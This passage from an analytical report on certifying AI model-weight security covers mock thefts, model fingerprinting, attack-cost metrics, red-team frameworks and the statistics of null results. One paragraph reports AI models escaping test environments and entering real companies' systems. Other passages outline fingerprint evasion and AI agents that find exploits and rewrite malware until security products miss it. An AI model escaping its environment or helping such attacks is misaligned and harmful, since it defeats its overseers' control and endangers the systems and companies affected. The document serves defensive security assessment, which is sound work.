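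Mock thefts come closest to measuring *d* directly. A company could have a small team copy a harmless file the size of the weights to an outside computer without warning the monitoring staff, then record whether anyone noticed and how long it took. Since the company stages every attempt, it knows how many its staff missed. The calculation for a run of failed attacks also applies here. At 95 percent confidence, noticing ten out of ten independent attempts supports a detection probability of at least 74 percent, and noticing 29 out of 29 supports at least 90 percent. A company could afford to stage 29 mock thefts, though not 29 OC5 operations.

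Microsoft attempted something related after losing its key. It gave each of the 46 hypotheses to teams that had to prove how the theft could have happened, that it could no longer happen that way, and that Microsoft would now detect it. The exercise was sensible but covered only methods that somebody at Microsoft had thought of. Mock thefts have the same limit. The monitoring staff might notice 90 percent of the staged attempts but 30 percent of the real ones, because a top-tier attacker would look for a method that the company had never rehearsed. With a prior of 20 percent, the assessor would then report a 2.4 percent chance of theft after a year with no detected theft, when the right figure was about 15 percent. Mock thefts are still much better than no measurement, and a poor result would be a good reason to refuse a certificate.

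The last approach is to look for the model after it has been stolen. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) describes fingerprints that consist of secret questions with distinctive answers. The owner finds such questions for a model or trains them into it, then asks a suspect model the same questions and checks whether the answers match. This tests whether a model that the owner can question descends from the owner's own. People sometimes catch leaked models in public. In 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and it turned out to be a company's internal model that early customers had received in confidence.

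Whoever runs a stolen model controls its answers, and Nasery and colleagues showed that a hostile host could defeat ten recent fingerprinting schemes while keeping the model useful. *iSeal* (2025) proposes an encrypted fingerprint to address this weakness. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports a more robust method, which compares how models carry out their computations. In its hardest test, an attacker who knew the whole procedure retrained two small models to disguise their origin. Their similarity to the originals, measured on 200 questions the attacker hadn't seen, fell only somewhat. Fingerprints may well become good enough to expose a company that sells access to a stolen model, but a state can keep the model inside its own agencies, where the owner can't query it.

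A friendly intelligence service might also come across the weights in the other state's networks. It could warn the company, or decide that a warning would reveal too much about how it knew.

### Certifiers without feedback

Weather forecasters can check their calibration by counting how often it rained on the days they gave an 80 percent chance of rain. If it rained on only half of those days, they can adjust. An assessor who certifies that weights have a 90 percent chance of staying safe for two years would need the same kind of record, but after two years the assessor learns only which clients noticed a theft.

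A comparison of two hypothetical assessors, each with 20 certified clients, shows how little this reveals. Each client of the good assessor has a 10 percent chance of having its weights stolen while the certificate lasts, and each client of the poor assessor has a 30 percent chance. The table gives the probability that none of an assessor's 20 clients reports a theft.

| Share of thefts that clients notice | Clean record for the good assessor | Clean record for the poor assessor |
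|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12% | 0.08% |
| 30% | 54% | 15% |
| 5% | 90% | 74% |

If clients noticed every theft, the good assessor would be about 150 times as likely as the poor one to have a clean record, and a regulator could soon tell them apart. When clients notice 5 percent of thefts, the good assessor is only 1.2 times as likely to have one. The poor assessor with unobservant clients is also far more likely to have a clean record than the good assessor whose clients notice every theft. Judging assessors by their records would therefore push them towards companies with weak monitoring, and punishing companies for reported thefts would give those companies a reason not to look hard for thefts.

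Insurers are sometimes better judges of risk than officials because they lose money when they are wrong. But a company can't claim for a theft it never noticed, so an insurer could underestimate the danger for years and still profit. Its premiums would come to reflect only the thefts that companies detect, and the public would bear the risk from the rest.

A law requiring companies to report thefts would help only with the thefts they notice. KQED, a Californian broadcaster, pointed out in July 2026 that no law then in force required AI companies to disclose publicly that a model had escaped its test environment. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed such escapes, and KQED cautioned that other companies might have had them too. By September, according to CNN and The Indian Express, Meta and Google had confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. These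 were escapes, not thefts of weights, but they show that a company with no publicly reported incidents may still have had some.

Attackers probably have the best data on detection. RAND cites a press report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. Such an agency knows how many operations it ran, which defenders don't know, and it can often tell when a victim has removed it from a network. If it shared even a rough success rate with a government assessor, the assessor would have a better starting point for *d* than any published statistic. But the estimate would apply only to that agency's methods against its own targets, and the assessor would have to ask the public to accept it without seeing the figures.

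## Measuring security by what an attack costs

Testing laboratories certify how long a safe resists people who attack it with particular tools, because nobody can prove that burglars will fail to open it. Some researchers want to measure computer security in a similar way, by the money, time or skill an attacker would need. An assessor could try to estimate this without knowing how many thefts had gone unnoticed, and a company would not have to claim that its model weights were safe from everyone.

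### Minutes of resistance

UL (2009), an American safety-testing company, sorts burglary-resistant safes into classes such as TL-15 and TXTL-60X6. The letters stand for the kinds of attack (TL for tools, TR for torches, TX for torches and explosives) and the number for minutes. X6 means the testers attack the body of the safe as well as the door. According to American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide*, a TL-15 safe must withstand two testers for 15 minutes of working time. They may use hammers of up to eight pounds, pry bars of up to five feet and ordinary drills. The safe fails if they open the door or make a hole of six square inches.

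The European test also counts how conspicuous the tools are. Standards Malaysia's *Secure storage units* (2014), which adopts the European text, calculates a safe's resistance as

*V* = (*t* × *c*) + *B*.

Here *t* is the number of minutes the tools are in use. The coefficient *c* is higher for tools whose noise, smoke or fumes might give the burglars away, and the highest coefficient of any tool used applies to the whole attack. *B* adds fixed points for each tool that is hard to get, carry or operate. If the testers need 12 minutes with tools whose highest coefficient is 10 and whose fixed points total 20, the result is 140 resistance units. For an opening about 30 centimetres wide, grade III requires 120 units and grade IV requires 180, so this safe could reach grade III at best. Grade X, the highest for a safe, requires 1,350.

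Testers study the technical drawings, may try out attacks beforehand, and must choose the plan they expect to give the lowest score. According to the standard, real burglars would probably take considerably longer. An owner can therefore compare the rating with the time guards need to arrive. But the test excludes picking the lock without damaging it, which a separate standard covers. It also doesn't measure how long the manager would keep the combination secret if a burglar threatened them.

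### The cost to break

Stuart Schechter, then at Harvard, proposed a comparable figure for software in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (2002). The "cost to break" is the lowest expected cost, for anyone, of finding and exploiting a flaw in a system. Schechter argued that software makers neglected security because customers had no way to compare it. Makers advertised security features instead, and their rivals copied the features. If one product cost $10,000 to break and another $100,000, customers would have a reason to pay more for the second.

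Cryptographers estimate the effort needed to break a cipher, which they call its work factor. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, and an attacker who guesses will, on average, find the right one after trying half of them. A machine that tested a billion billion keys a second would need about five trillion years. That estimate holds only until somebody finds a better method than guessing, as happened with HAWK.

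Time-to-compromise models measure the effort of an attack in hours or days. Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), the manual for an international scheme that certifies security products, gives an example. Users of a terminal choose a code of at least four digits, with no repeated digits and no runs such as 4567. There are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 four-digit codes without repeats, and removing the 14 runs leaves 5,026. An attacker needs an average of 2,513 guesses to find a code, which takes about 42 hours because the terminal's locking feature allows only 60 guesses an hour.

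Both calculations work because they cover only guessing, and the designers know how many possibilities there are. A browser's designers don't know how many flaws it contains or how long the next one would take to find. Schechter proposed estimating the cost of finding a flaw from the prices that people who look for flaws accept.

### What a bounty shows

A bounty is a reward for reporting a flaw. If somebody claims a $50,000 bounty for a working exploit, a thief could presumably have bought the exploit for the same amount. The software therefore cost at most $50,000 to break, and possibly much less.

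Schechter also wanted to use bounties to show the minimum cost of breaking a product. A company would pay for every new flaw, fix each one, and raise the reward gradually to avoid overpaying. Once the reports stopped, it could claim that breaking the product cost at least as much as the current reward, since anyone able to find a flaw for less would have collected the money. RSA, an encryption company, had offered up to $200,000 to anyone who broke its keys, and Schechter thought the offer may have helped its system become a standard.

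An unclaimed bounty is much weaker evidence than a claimed one, partly because searches can fail by chance. Suppose each search costs $50,000 and has a 10 percent chance of finding a flaw, so the expected cost of finding one is $500,000. If the company offers $1 million and five people search independently, the chance that all five fail is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. The company would then conclude that finding a flaw costs at least $1 million, which is twice the expected cost. It usually doesn't know how many people searched.

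Schechter's argument also assumes that everyone who can find a flaw cheaply wants the reward. If a state outbids the company for an independent researcher's exploit, the minimum still holds, because the state has paid more than the reward. But a state's own salaried researchers may find flaws for less than the reward and never report them. Criminals can also claim bounties and still steal. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an extortionist who claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the same person had broken into and extorted.

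For model weights, a bounty is also limited by what its rules can allow. A company can invite strangers to look for flaws in its login page, but hardly to bribe its engineers or tamper with its suppliers' products.

Exploit sales give similar evidence. A completed sale shows that a buyer could get the exploit for that price, but an advertised price doesn't show that anyone has one to sell. RAND illustrates a common method, which it goes on to criticise, with an estimate of $500,000 to buy or develop a Chrome exploit that lets an attacker run code on a victim's computer. It does not present the figure as the price of an actual sale.

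### Scoring an attack

Common Criteria rates attacks in points rather than money. Evaluators work out how someone could defeat a product, test the attack where necessary, and score it on five factors. The European Union's first cybersecurity certification scheme builds on Common Criteria (Malacario, Persia and Di Pietro, 2026). The table shows some of the scores.

| Factor | Easiest for the attacker | In between | Hardest |
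|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day: 0 | Up to a month: 4; three months: 10; six months: 17 | Over six months: 19 |
| Expertise | Layman: 0 | Proficient: 3; expert: 6 | Experts in several fields: 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public: 0 | Restricted: 3; sensitive: 7 | Known to only a few people: 11 |
| Access | Unlimited: 0 | Less than a day: 1; less than a month: 4 | A month or more: 10 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Specialised: 4; custom-made: 7 | Several custom-made types: 9 |

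An attack's total score determines its attack potential, meaning how capable an attacker would have to be to carry it out. The product's result depends on the successful attack with the lowest score.

| Lowest score of a successful attack | Attack potential needed | Highest test level the product can pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-basic | AVA_VAN.2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.3 |
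| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond high | AVA_VAN.5 |

Suppose a company keeps the key to its encrypted weights in a tamper-resistant device that anyone can buy. Specialists in electronics and cryptography could extract the key after six months, using public information, standard equipment and their own copies of the device. Their attack scores 25 points (8 for expertise, 17 for time and 0 for each of the other factors), so the device can still pass AVA_VAN.5, the highest level. An attack that takes a single expert seven months also scores 25, with 6 points for expertise and 19 for time.

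The highest rating therefore means that attackers with "high" potential should fail, and in this scheme "high" ends well below what a state can do. Evaluators may know about a flaw and leave it in place because exploiting it would take an attacker "beyond high". The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022) says evaluators don't have to test attacks that need more than the assumed potential. The scale also stops distinguishing attackers long before it reaches OC5. Time beyond six months adds no points, and the number of people isn't scored, so two specialists working for seven months can score as many points for time and expertise as 1,000 specialists working for five years.

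Common Criteria says its point values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for different technologies. The vulnerability analysis excludes weaknesses in the cryptographic algorithms themselves, much as the safe test excludes picking the lock. The points also leave out motivation, although the manual says a highly motivated attacker is likely to acquire whatever skills and resources the attack requires.

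Despite these limits, the method suits some products well. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) sets out the EU scheme's version of the table for smartcards, such as the chips in bank cards. An evaluator can buy many identical cards and destroy them one after another. Slides by CESTI LETI, a French evaluation laboratory, describe cards at what was then the top level as resistant to *known* attacks. An AI company, by contrast, is a changing collection of thousands of products and the people who run them. A certificate for the device that holds the key would not cover an administrator who is allowed to use the key.

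### A capability used forty times

Drilling through a second safe takes about as long as drilling through the first, but an exploit that took a lot of work to develop can often be reused with little. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024) has evaluators score discovering an attack separately from repeating it, because anyone can repeat an attack once a script for it is on the internet. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO L1+ Application of Attack Potential* (2021) makes the same distinction for software.

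Both methods then add the two scores. In the smartcard table, according to GlobalPlatform's *Attack Experts WG for CSVF* (2026), a card resists attackers of high potential if the total is at least 31. If finding an attack scores 27 and repeating it scores 4, the card reaches that threshold, but for anyone who already has the script, the attack scores only 4.

RAND objects to cost estimates because states usually develop capabilities in advance and use them repeatedly, so one more attack costs them far less than the whole programme. Suppose a state spends $10 million on a way into a widely used product and uses it in 40 operations. The development cost is then $250,000 per operation. An assessor who correctly estimated the $10 million but treated it as the development cost of a single operation would overstate that cost by a factor of 40.

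Criminals reuse attacks too. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who found one attack that worked against AI companies and tried it, with small changes, on about thirty of them in roughly four days.

Schechter had seen the difficulty. He suggested that a system costing at least $1,000 to break might be strong enough to protect $100, but added in a footnote that this assumed the thief couldn't spread the cost over ten or more thefts. Schechter and Smith (2003), in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, worked out what happens when the thief can. Each use of an exploit carries some probability, *P*, that defenders discover the flaw and fix it everywhere. On average the exploit then lasts for 1/*P* uses. If developing it cost *C*, the development cost per operation is

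*C* ÷ (1/*P*) = *C* × *P*.

| Chance that one use exposes the capability | Average number of uses | Share of a $10 million development cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 40 | $250,000 |
| 10% | 10 | $1 million |
| 25% | 4 | $2.5 million |
| 50% | 2 | $5 million |
| 100% | 1 | $10 million |

Under the formula, an attack also costs money when the state already has the capability, because each use puts that capability at risk. With a 2.5 percent chance of having to spend another $10 million to replace it, the average replacement cost is $250,000 per operation.

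Defenders can therefore make attacks more expensive without fixing any particular flaw. If they double the chance of exposing an exploit, each use costs the attacker twice as much. Schechter and Smith recommend custom monitoring tools, because a thief can buy a standard one and practise against it, and they argue that victims who share what they learn make everyone a less attractive target. But the cost estimate also depends on the chance of detection, *P*, which nobody can measure well for the most capable attackers. An assessor who knows exactly what the capability cost to develop, but can only place *P* between 2.5 and 50 percent, would estimate a cost per use anywhere from $250,000 to $5 million.

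### The cheapest way in

Since attackers can choose their route, the figure that matters is the cost of the cheapest one. Suppose an assessor has priced three ways to steal a company's weights:

| Route | Estimated cost to the attacker |
|---|---|
| A series of software exploits | $10 million |
| Tampering with a supplier's product | $3 million |
| Bribing an administrator | $1 million |

The cost to break is $1 million, and better software would not raise it. The price of a bribe is the hardest of the three to estimate, because an assessor can't expect employees to say honestly what they would accept, and a threat may cost the state almost nothing. Hardware can also be cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device, though the attacker still has to get someone to plug it in.

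The table covers only the routes that somebody has thought of and priced. Adding a fourth route could lower the minimum cost but never raise it. Even with perfect estimates, the assessor would know only that a theft costs *at most* $1 million. A certificate would have to state that it costs *at least* some amount, which requires proving that there are no cheaper routes, and the cost metric was meant to make that proof unnecessary.

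Even if the assessor had a reliable minimum cost for an attack, it would have to exceed what the attacker expects to gain. A thief who cares only about money will attack if the value of the weights, multiplied by the chance of success, exceeds the cost of the operation. If the weights are worth $1 billion to a state and the chance of success is 20 percent, an attack is worthwhile at any cost below $200 million. That figure is close to the reported training cost of Gemini Ultra, and a state that wanted to gain a military advantage or deny one to a rival might pay more than any commercial valuation suggests. To demonstrate a $200 million minimum with Schechter's method, the company would have to offer that much for a single flaw.

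States can afford operations on this scale. RAND cites a US defence budget of at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, so a $200 million operation would have taken about 5 percent of it. North Korea allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million on its cyber forces. It might hesitate to spend a quarter to half of that on one theft, so a high cost could deter some states while barely affecting others.

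### How AI changes the price

An estimate of attack cost also goes out of date, and AI is probably making this happen faster. In a September 2026 report on people who had misused its models between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic concluded that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between well-funded state operations and individuals. A hacktivist, several criminals and a state spy had each attacked multiple victims in campaigns that would have required many skilled people a year earlier.

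A Chinese-speaking group set up AI agents to take apart the software of network appliances, guess where it might be vulnerable, write exploits and test them on the group's own copies of the products. The agents worked around the clock, and one workflow yielded more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. If that workflow had cost $20,000 a month to run and only three of the findings had been usable, each would have cost less than $7,000. Those costs are invented, and network appliances may be easier targets than Chrome, so the result isn't directly comparable with $500,000. But it shows how quickly an estimate based on human labour could become wrong.

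CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) attributes this work to two undergraduates. Anthropic describes a larger group that included two undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. The case is therefore better evidence that AI multiplies the output of trained people than that it turns beginners into experts.

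AI can also make defences lose their value sooner. A Russian espionage group used agents that tested its malware against security products and rewrote it until they no longer recognised it. Previously the group would have had to pay programmers to do this each time. Some attackers don't pay for the AI either. The hacktivist ran a campaign for a month on stolen API keys, so the usage was billed to other people.

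Anthropic says that it chose notable cases, not typical ones. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a larger sample of 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. An account holder's technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the risk score. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise, and the scores measure how worrying the activity was, not whether it succeeded or what it cost. Neither study shows that a small group can now match 1,000 specialists with decades of state infrastructure, but they do suggest that less ambitious attacks are getting cheaper.

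The same change could affect a Common Criteria rating. Suppose an AI model lets one proficient person carry out the attack on the key-storage device in a month:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Six months: 17 | One month: 4 |
| Expertise | Experts in several fields: 8 | One proficient person: 3 |
| Knowledge, access and equipment | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 25, beyond high | 7, basic |

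The device hasn't changed, but it has gone from passing the highest level to failing the lowest. The manual already tells evaluators of combined products to re-examine an old flaw if new technology has made it much easier to exploit. A cost certificate would need a similar rule and a short expiry date. If attack costs halved every year, a system that cost $40 million to break at certification would cost $10 million to break two years later.

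Exploit prices are hard to use for following the trend because they combine several effects. AI could lower prices by making flaws easier to find, or raise them by helping defenders fix the easy ones. The price also leaves out how long an exploit keeps working. At $500,000, an exploit that lasts 6.9 years, the average that Ablon and Bogart found, costs about $72,000 per year of use. If faster patching cut its life to one year, the cost per year would rise to $500,000 at the same price. A useful price index would therefore have to record how long exploits last, and neither brokers nor states have much reason to publish that.

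### Ranking designs

Defenders can reply that they rarely need the exact figure. A company choosing between two ways to store its weights mainly wants to know which is harder to attack, and an error that changes both estimates by the same factor doesn't affect the ranking. Suppose an assessor estimates that design A would cost $2 million to break and design B $8 million. If states' existing tools reduce both costs by a factor of ten, the true figures are $200,000 and $800,000, and B is still four times as expensive to break.

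The reply is good, and Schechter's original purpose was to compare products. But the errors aren't always equal. If a state already has an exploit for a component that only design B uses, breaking B might cost it $100,000, and A would be the better choice. The company can reduce this risk by comparing designs that share most of their components, or by preferring a design that forces an attacker to defeat several unrelated products.

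Rough cost estimates can also show where to spend money. In the example with three routes, a company might use its next $500,000 to improve its software or to require a second, randomly chosen approver for administrators' actions. If the second approver raises the cost of a successful bribe from $1 million to $5 million, the cheapest known route becomes the supplier, at $3 million. Spending the same amount on software would leave the cheapest route at $1 million. The company would make the same choice if every estimate were ten times too high.

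The assessor would have to publish the assumptions behind such a comparison, including which attack routes have prices and who estimated those prices. Otherwise a board or a regulator might take the $3 million figure as a guarantee. According to Schneier on Security's *Economics of Information Security*, Schechter has also written about how hard it is to model attacks over a network the way economists model burglary.

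### Which security levels a price could support

A cost figure is most useful at SL3. Many of the outsiders SL3 covers are criminals who want a profit, so a higher cost should lead some of them to choose other targets. They also resemble the people who claim bounties and sell exploits, so an unclaimed bounty is somewhat better evidence about them than about states. The Russian-speaking criminal who attacked thirty AI companies also tried more than a dozen ways to access an unreleased Claude model, and according to Anthropic all of them failed.

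Even at SL3, a cost figure could only supplement other evidence. The level also covers disgruntled employees, who may already have the access that an outsider would have to buy. A criminal might also sell the weights to a state, and they would then be worth far more than the $1.5 million to $2.5 million that the same Russian-speaking criminal sought for another victim's stolen data.

At SL4, the estimated cost of an attack could help a company choose between designs, but it could not justify a certificate on its own. OC4 includes states that run more than 100 operations a year and can spread the cost of a capability over many of them, so an assessor would need to know which capabilities those states already have and how often using one exposes it. An intelligence agency might be able to estimate this for some products, but a commercial assessor could not.

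At SL5, a cost figure could justify refusing a certificate but not granting one. If testers steal the weights for $2 million, the system does not resist an operation with a budget of up to $1 billion. If they fail after spending $2 million, they have used only one five-hundredth of what such an operation could spend.

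## What red-team results can show

Cost estimates depend on guesses about attackers. A company can instead hire skilled people to attack it and see whether they reach the weights. An ordinary penetration test usually looks for technical flaws in one system at a time, while a red team pursues a goal, such as copying a particular file, by exploiting weaknesses in software, buildings and people in any combination its rules permit.

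Banks have the most developed rules for these exercises. British regulators have used a programme called CBEST since 2014, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST implementation guide*. The European Central Bank (ECB) offers national authorities a common method in its *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025). An EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), requires significant financial institutions to run such a test at least every three years, as the law firm A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025) explains. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) contains the detailed rules under DORA, which closely follow TIBER-EU.

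### How a test of a bank runs

In a TIBER-EU test, the bank first lists its critical functions and attaches "flags" to them, which the testers will try to reach. At an AI company, a flag might be a harmless file stored beside the weights. A small control team inside the bank knows about the test, but the security staff, known as the blue team, do not. The European Commission reasons that staff who expected a test would be more alert than usual, which would change the result.

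An outside intelligence firm then spends four to six weeks working out who might attack the bank and what they could learn about it beforehand. The control team chooses at least three of the scenarios the firm suggests. One of these may use methods that nobody has yet seen in a real attack. The testers turn the scenarios into a plan that lists permitted and forbidden methods.

The attack on the bank's live systems lasts at least twelve weeks. If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as a login or a description of an internal network, if the supervising authority agrees. The team records every leg-up, and it should not hand over the flag or switch off security controls. If the staff catch the testers and the test can't continue in secret, they may work together as a last resort. In one version, "catch-and-release", the testers resume after each detection.

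The testers deliver their report within four weeks of the end of the attack, and the blue team has up to ten weeks to describe what it noticed. The two sides then replay the attack step by step and discuss what the testers could have achieved with more time and resources. Finally, the bank writes a repair plan that gives the cause of each weakness, the remedy and the people responsible for it.

The authority ends the process by signing an attestation that the test followed the rules. The attestation gives the dates and lists the functions the testers attacked and any they left out, but it doesn't certify that the bank is secure. The ECB says that a test does not end in a "pass or fail", and calls tests "snapshots rather than comprehensive assessments". Assessors can honestly issue this kind of certificate for a red-team exercise, but it is much narrower than a certificate of resistance.

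### What the bank tests found

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic*, published in January 2026, summarises 13 assessments of banks, insurers and other financial firms. The testers mostly imitated highly capable state hackers, organised criminals and malicious insiders. They got past helpdesks that barely checked who was calling, found passwords in spreadsheets and open file shares, and exploited computers without the latest updates. Some firms had not properly separated the systems used to try out new code from those that serve customers. The Bank counted 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per assessment. These are steps in an attack, such as stealing a password or moving to another machine, so the number doesn't show how often the testers reached their final goal.

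The findings are good evidence that red teams discover weaknesses that other checks miss, since large financial firms already employ many auditors. The same firms had rated their own threat-intelligence work, meaning how well they collect and use information about attackers, above target in every area. The contrast between these ratings and the findings suggests some caution about self-assessment, although a firm can be good at studying attackers and still store passwords badly.

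Red-team findings are weaker evidence about defences against rare methods. Testers imitating a foreign intelligence service have no reason to use an exotic attack if the helpdesk will reset a password for them. A company has to repair these ordinary weaknesses before a later test can show how it would cope with an attacker who has to work harder.

### Imitating a top-tier attacker

RAND's benchmarks for AI companies include security tests that become harder at each level. SL2 requires an accredited outside firm to review the system and try to break in. At SL3, the company must hire an elite outside team, give it the system's design and code, and provide employee credentials so that it can act as a disloyal insider. The team can also request any other access that would let it test more of the system. SL4 adds continuing research into attacks on the interfaces to the weights, attempts to get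 past physical security, and manual and automated attempts to copy the weights. The team also needs experience of dealing with intelligence agencies. SL5 adds an active search for critical flaws such as zero-days.

These requirements leave a lot of room for interpretation. The SL3 team must have "substantial funding", for example, but RAND doesn't name a sum. One company might pay for four people for a month and another for twenty people for a year, and both could claim to have met the requirement.

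*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) proposes that the field write more precise specifications. It draws on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 people from industry, government and research, who ranked this project second among all the proposals for cost-effectiveness. Companies can already hire teams that imitate OC3 and some OC4 attackers, though often at a high price. According to Gekker and colleagues, no commercial service can fully simulate OC5 attackers.

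Their solution is to give the testers some of what a state would already have. Under a specification for OC5, the testers would get insider credentials, physical entry to buildings, and as much knowledge of the design as spies could realistically have gathered. The test would also simulate zero-days, for instance by letting the testers run commands on one of the company's servers as if they had broken in through an unknown flaw. The specification would state the budget and the required person-years of expert work, and would allow malware, deception of employees, and real or simulated human spying.

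Gekker and colleagues also want repair deadlines, such as two weeks for urgent flaws and four for other serious ones, followed by a retest. The specification should define what happens when testers find a weakness but can't exploit it. This matters most for OC5, because a state might be able to exploit a weakness that the testers couldn't.

Three of the twelve researchers work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming to AI companies and governments, and two of those three are founders who own part of it. They disclose that the proposal is directly aligned with Irregular's services and could expand its market, and that Irregular staff helped design the interviews and the workshop. RAND gave this disclosure to its peer reviewers and asked them to look for bias. The statement that commercial teams fall short of OC5 is fairly credible, since Irregular is admitting a limit of its own product, but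 the high ranking for cost-effectiveness deserves more caution.

### Starting from inside

In an assumed-access test, the company gives the testers a foothold in its network, such as a login, instead of making them break in. This makes the result more informative. Suppose a route to the weights exists, and a team has a 20 percent chance of getting into the network and then a 60 percent chance of finding the rest of the route. A team that starts outside will find the whole route only 12 percent of the time, and when it fails, it will usually be because it couldn't get in. If the company gives the team a login, its chance of finding the rest of the route is 60 percent. The test no longer measures how hard it is to get a login, but it is realistic to assume that a state that can recruit an employee or use a zero-day can get one.

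The record of leg-ups is also useful when the testers succeed. Suppose they reach the flag after being given an engineer's login and control of one storage server. The company then knows that anyone with both could take the weights, and the assessor can ask how hard it would be for a state to get them. If the testers fail even with both, the company can claim that this team, with this access and effort, did not reach the weights, which is precise enough for others to check.

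Someone still has to decide how much help to give the testers. If they get too little, they imitate a weaker attacker. If they get an administrator's account that can copy the weights, they succeed at once and nobody learns anything. The ECB's rule against switching off controls for the testers is sensible for a bank, but an OC5 attacker might be able to switch them off.

RAND partly addresses this by requiring independent layers of security, each of which should hold even if all the others have failed. In the SL3 benchmark, testers attack each layer separately, and the failure of one counts as a failure of the whole system. Suppose that after such tests a state still has a 50 percent chance of getting through any given layer. If the eight layers that SL5 requires really are independent, its chance of getting through all of them is 0.5⁸, or 0.4 percent, so eight mediocre results would together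 be strong evidence of security. But if there is also a 10 percent chance that a single weakness defeats every layer, such as a shared supplier or an administrator who controls them all, the state's overall chance of success is just over 10 percent. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the layers aren't independent, which testing them one by one can't rule out.

### The weight of a null result

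When the testers don't reach their goal, the meaning of the null result depends on how likely they were to succeed if a route existed. Statisticians call this the power of a test. Let *r* be the chance, before the test, that the system has a route the attacker could use, and let *w* be the power of the team. The chance that a route exists after a null result is

*r*(1 − *w*) / [*r*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *r*)].

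The formula for a year without alarms also applies to a red-team test that finds nothing, with the detection probability replaced by the team's power, which is its chance of finding a usable route if one exists. Suppose an assessor starts with a 90 percent chance that a route exists, and the team's power is 60 percent. Of 100 such systems, 90 have a route, and the team misses it in 36 of them. The team also finds nothing in the 10 systems without a route, so 36 of its 46 null results, or 78 percent, are for systems that have one. If the team's power is only 10 percent, the figure is 89 percent, so a null result hardly changes the assessor's opinion.

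| Power of the team | Starting from 90% | Starting from 50% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 47% | 18% |
| 60% | 78% | 29% | 9% |
| 90% | 47% | 9% | 2.4% |
| 99% | 8% | 1% | 0.2% |

A single team would need a power of almost 99 percent to bring a 90 percent chance down to 10 percent. The table also shows why a null result wouldn't settle the disagreement among RAND's experts about the highest levels. After a null result from a test with 60 percent power, a pessimist who started at 90 percent would be at 78 percent, and an optimist who started at 20 percent would be at 9 percent. They would give opposite advice about a certificate.

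Power also depends on which attacker is being considered. A good commercial team might find 60 percent of the routes open to a criminal gang but only 10 percent of those open to a state, because many of the state's routes involve zero-days, suppliers or people that the team isn't allowed to touch. The same null result can therefore be decent evidence for SL3 but almost worthless as evidence for SL5. Readers can't see this difference if a report states only that "the red team did not reach the weights".

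Hiring more teams helps if they work differently. If five independent teams with 60 percent power all failed, the chance that a route exists would fall from 90 percent to about 8 percent. With 10 percent power, 42 teams would have to fail to bring it below 10 percent. But suppose each team has 60 percent power because all commercial teams would find the same six of ten possible routes and miss the other four. The first null result then leaves a 78 percent chance of a route, and four more null results don't lower it. This is a good reason to vary attack strategies from one exercise to the next, as Gekker and colleagues ask.

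### Measuring the testers

All of this requires a figure for power, which testers rarely supply. The company could try to measure it by having a trusted group secretly plant ten routes to a dummy file, for example through a badly configured server or a doctored software package. Because the total number of planted flaws is known, unlike the number of real ones, the company can calculate what share the red team finds.

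If the team finds six of the ten planted routes, the best estimate of its power is 60 percent, but with so small a sample the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 26 to 88 percent. Suppose an assessor starts out 90 percent sure that the real system has a route, and the team finds none. The chance that one exists would still be anywhere from 52 to 87 percent. If the team had found 60 of 100 planted routes, that range would narrow to 73 to 82 percent, but no human team could work through 100 routes in one exercise.

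A larger sample would not correct for planted routes that are too easy to find. The people who plant them can use only methods they know about, and they may choose ones that a competent tester should find. If the team finds 60 percent of the planted routes but would find only 10 percent of a state's, the assessor will report a 78 percent chance of a remaining route instead of 89 percent. An assessor who started at 20 percent would report 9 percent instead of 18. The two-team estimate of how many software flaws remain is also too low, for much the same reason.

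Planting flaws is also dangerous, because a real thief could use them. The company could build them into an isolated copy of its systems, although a copy lacks the employees and habits that make a live test realistic. Or it could plant routes in the live system that lead only to a decoy, and watch those routes constantly. When the testers used a planted route, the planters would have to tell the control team and close the route. Otherwise the testers might reach the dummy file in the first week and stop looking for real routes.

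A cheaper method is to keep one team's findings secret until a second team finishes. If the first team found ten routes and the second finds four of them, the second team's power is about 40 percent against routes the first could find. Nobody has to invent realistic flaws, because these are real, but the company must leave them open for longer. It could reduce the danger by limiting the method to flaws that need an insider's access and by monitoring them closely.

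Gekker and colleagues call for studies of whether security assessments find real vulnerabilities, whether different assessors reach the same results, and whether organisations that score well have fewer incidents. Planting known flaws in a system could help test the first, and having several teams assess the same system could help test the second. The third would be hard to study for the most capable attackers, because their thefts may go unnoticed.

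### One success is enough

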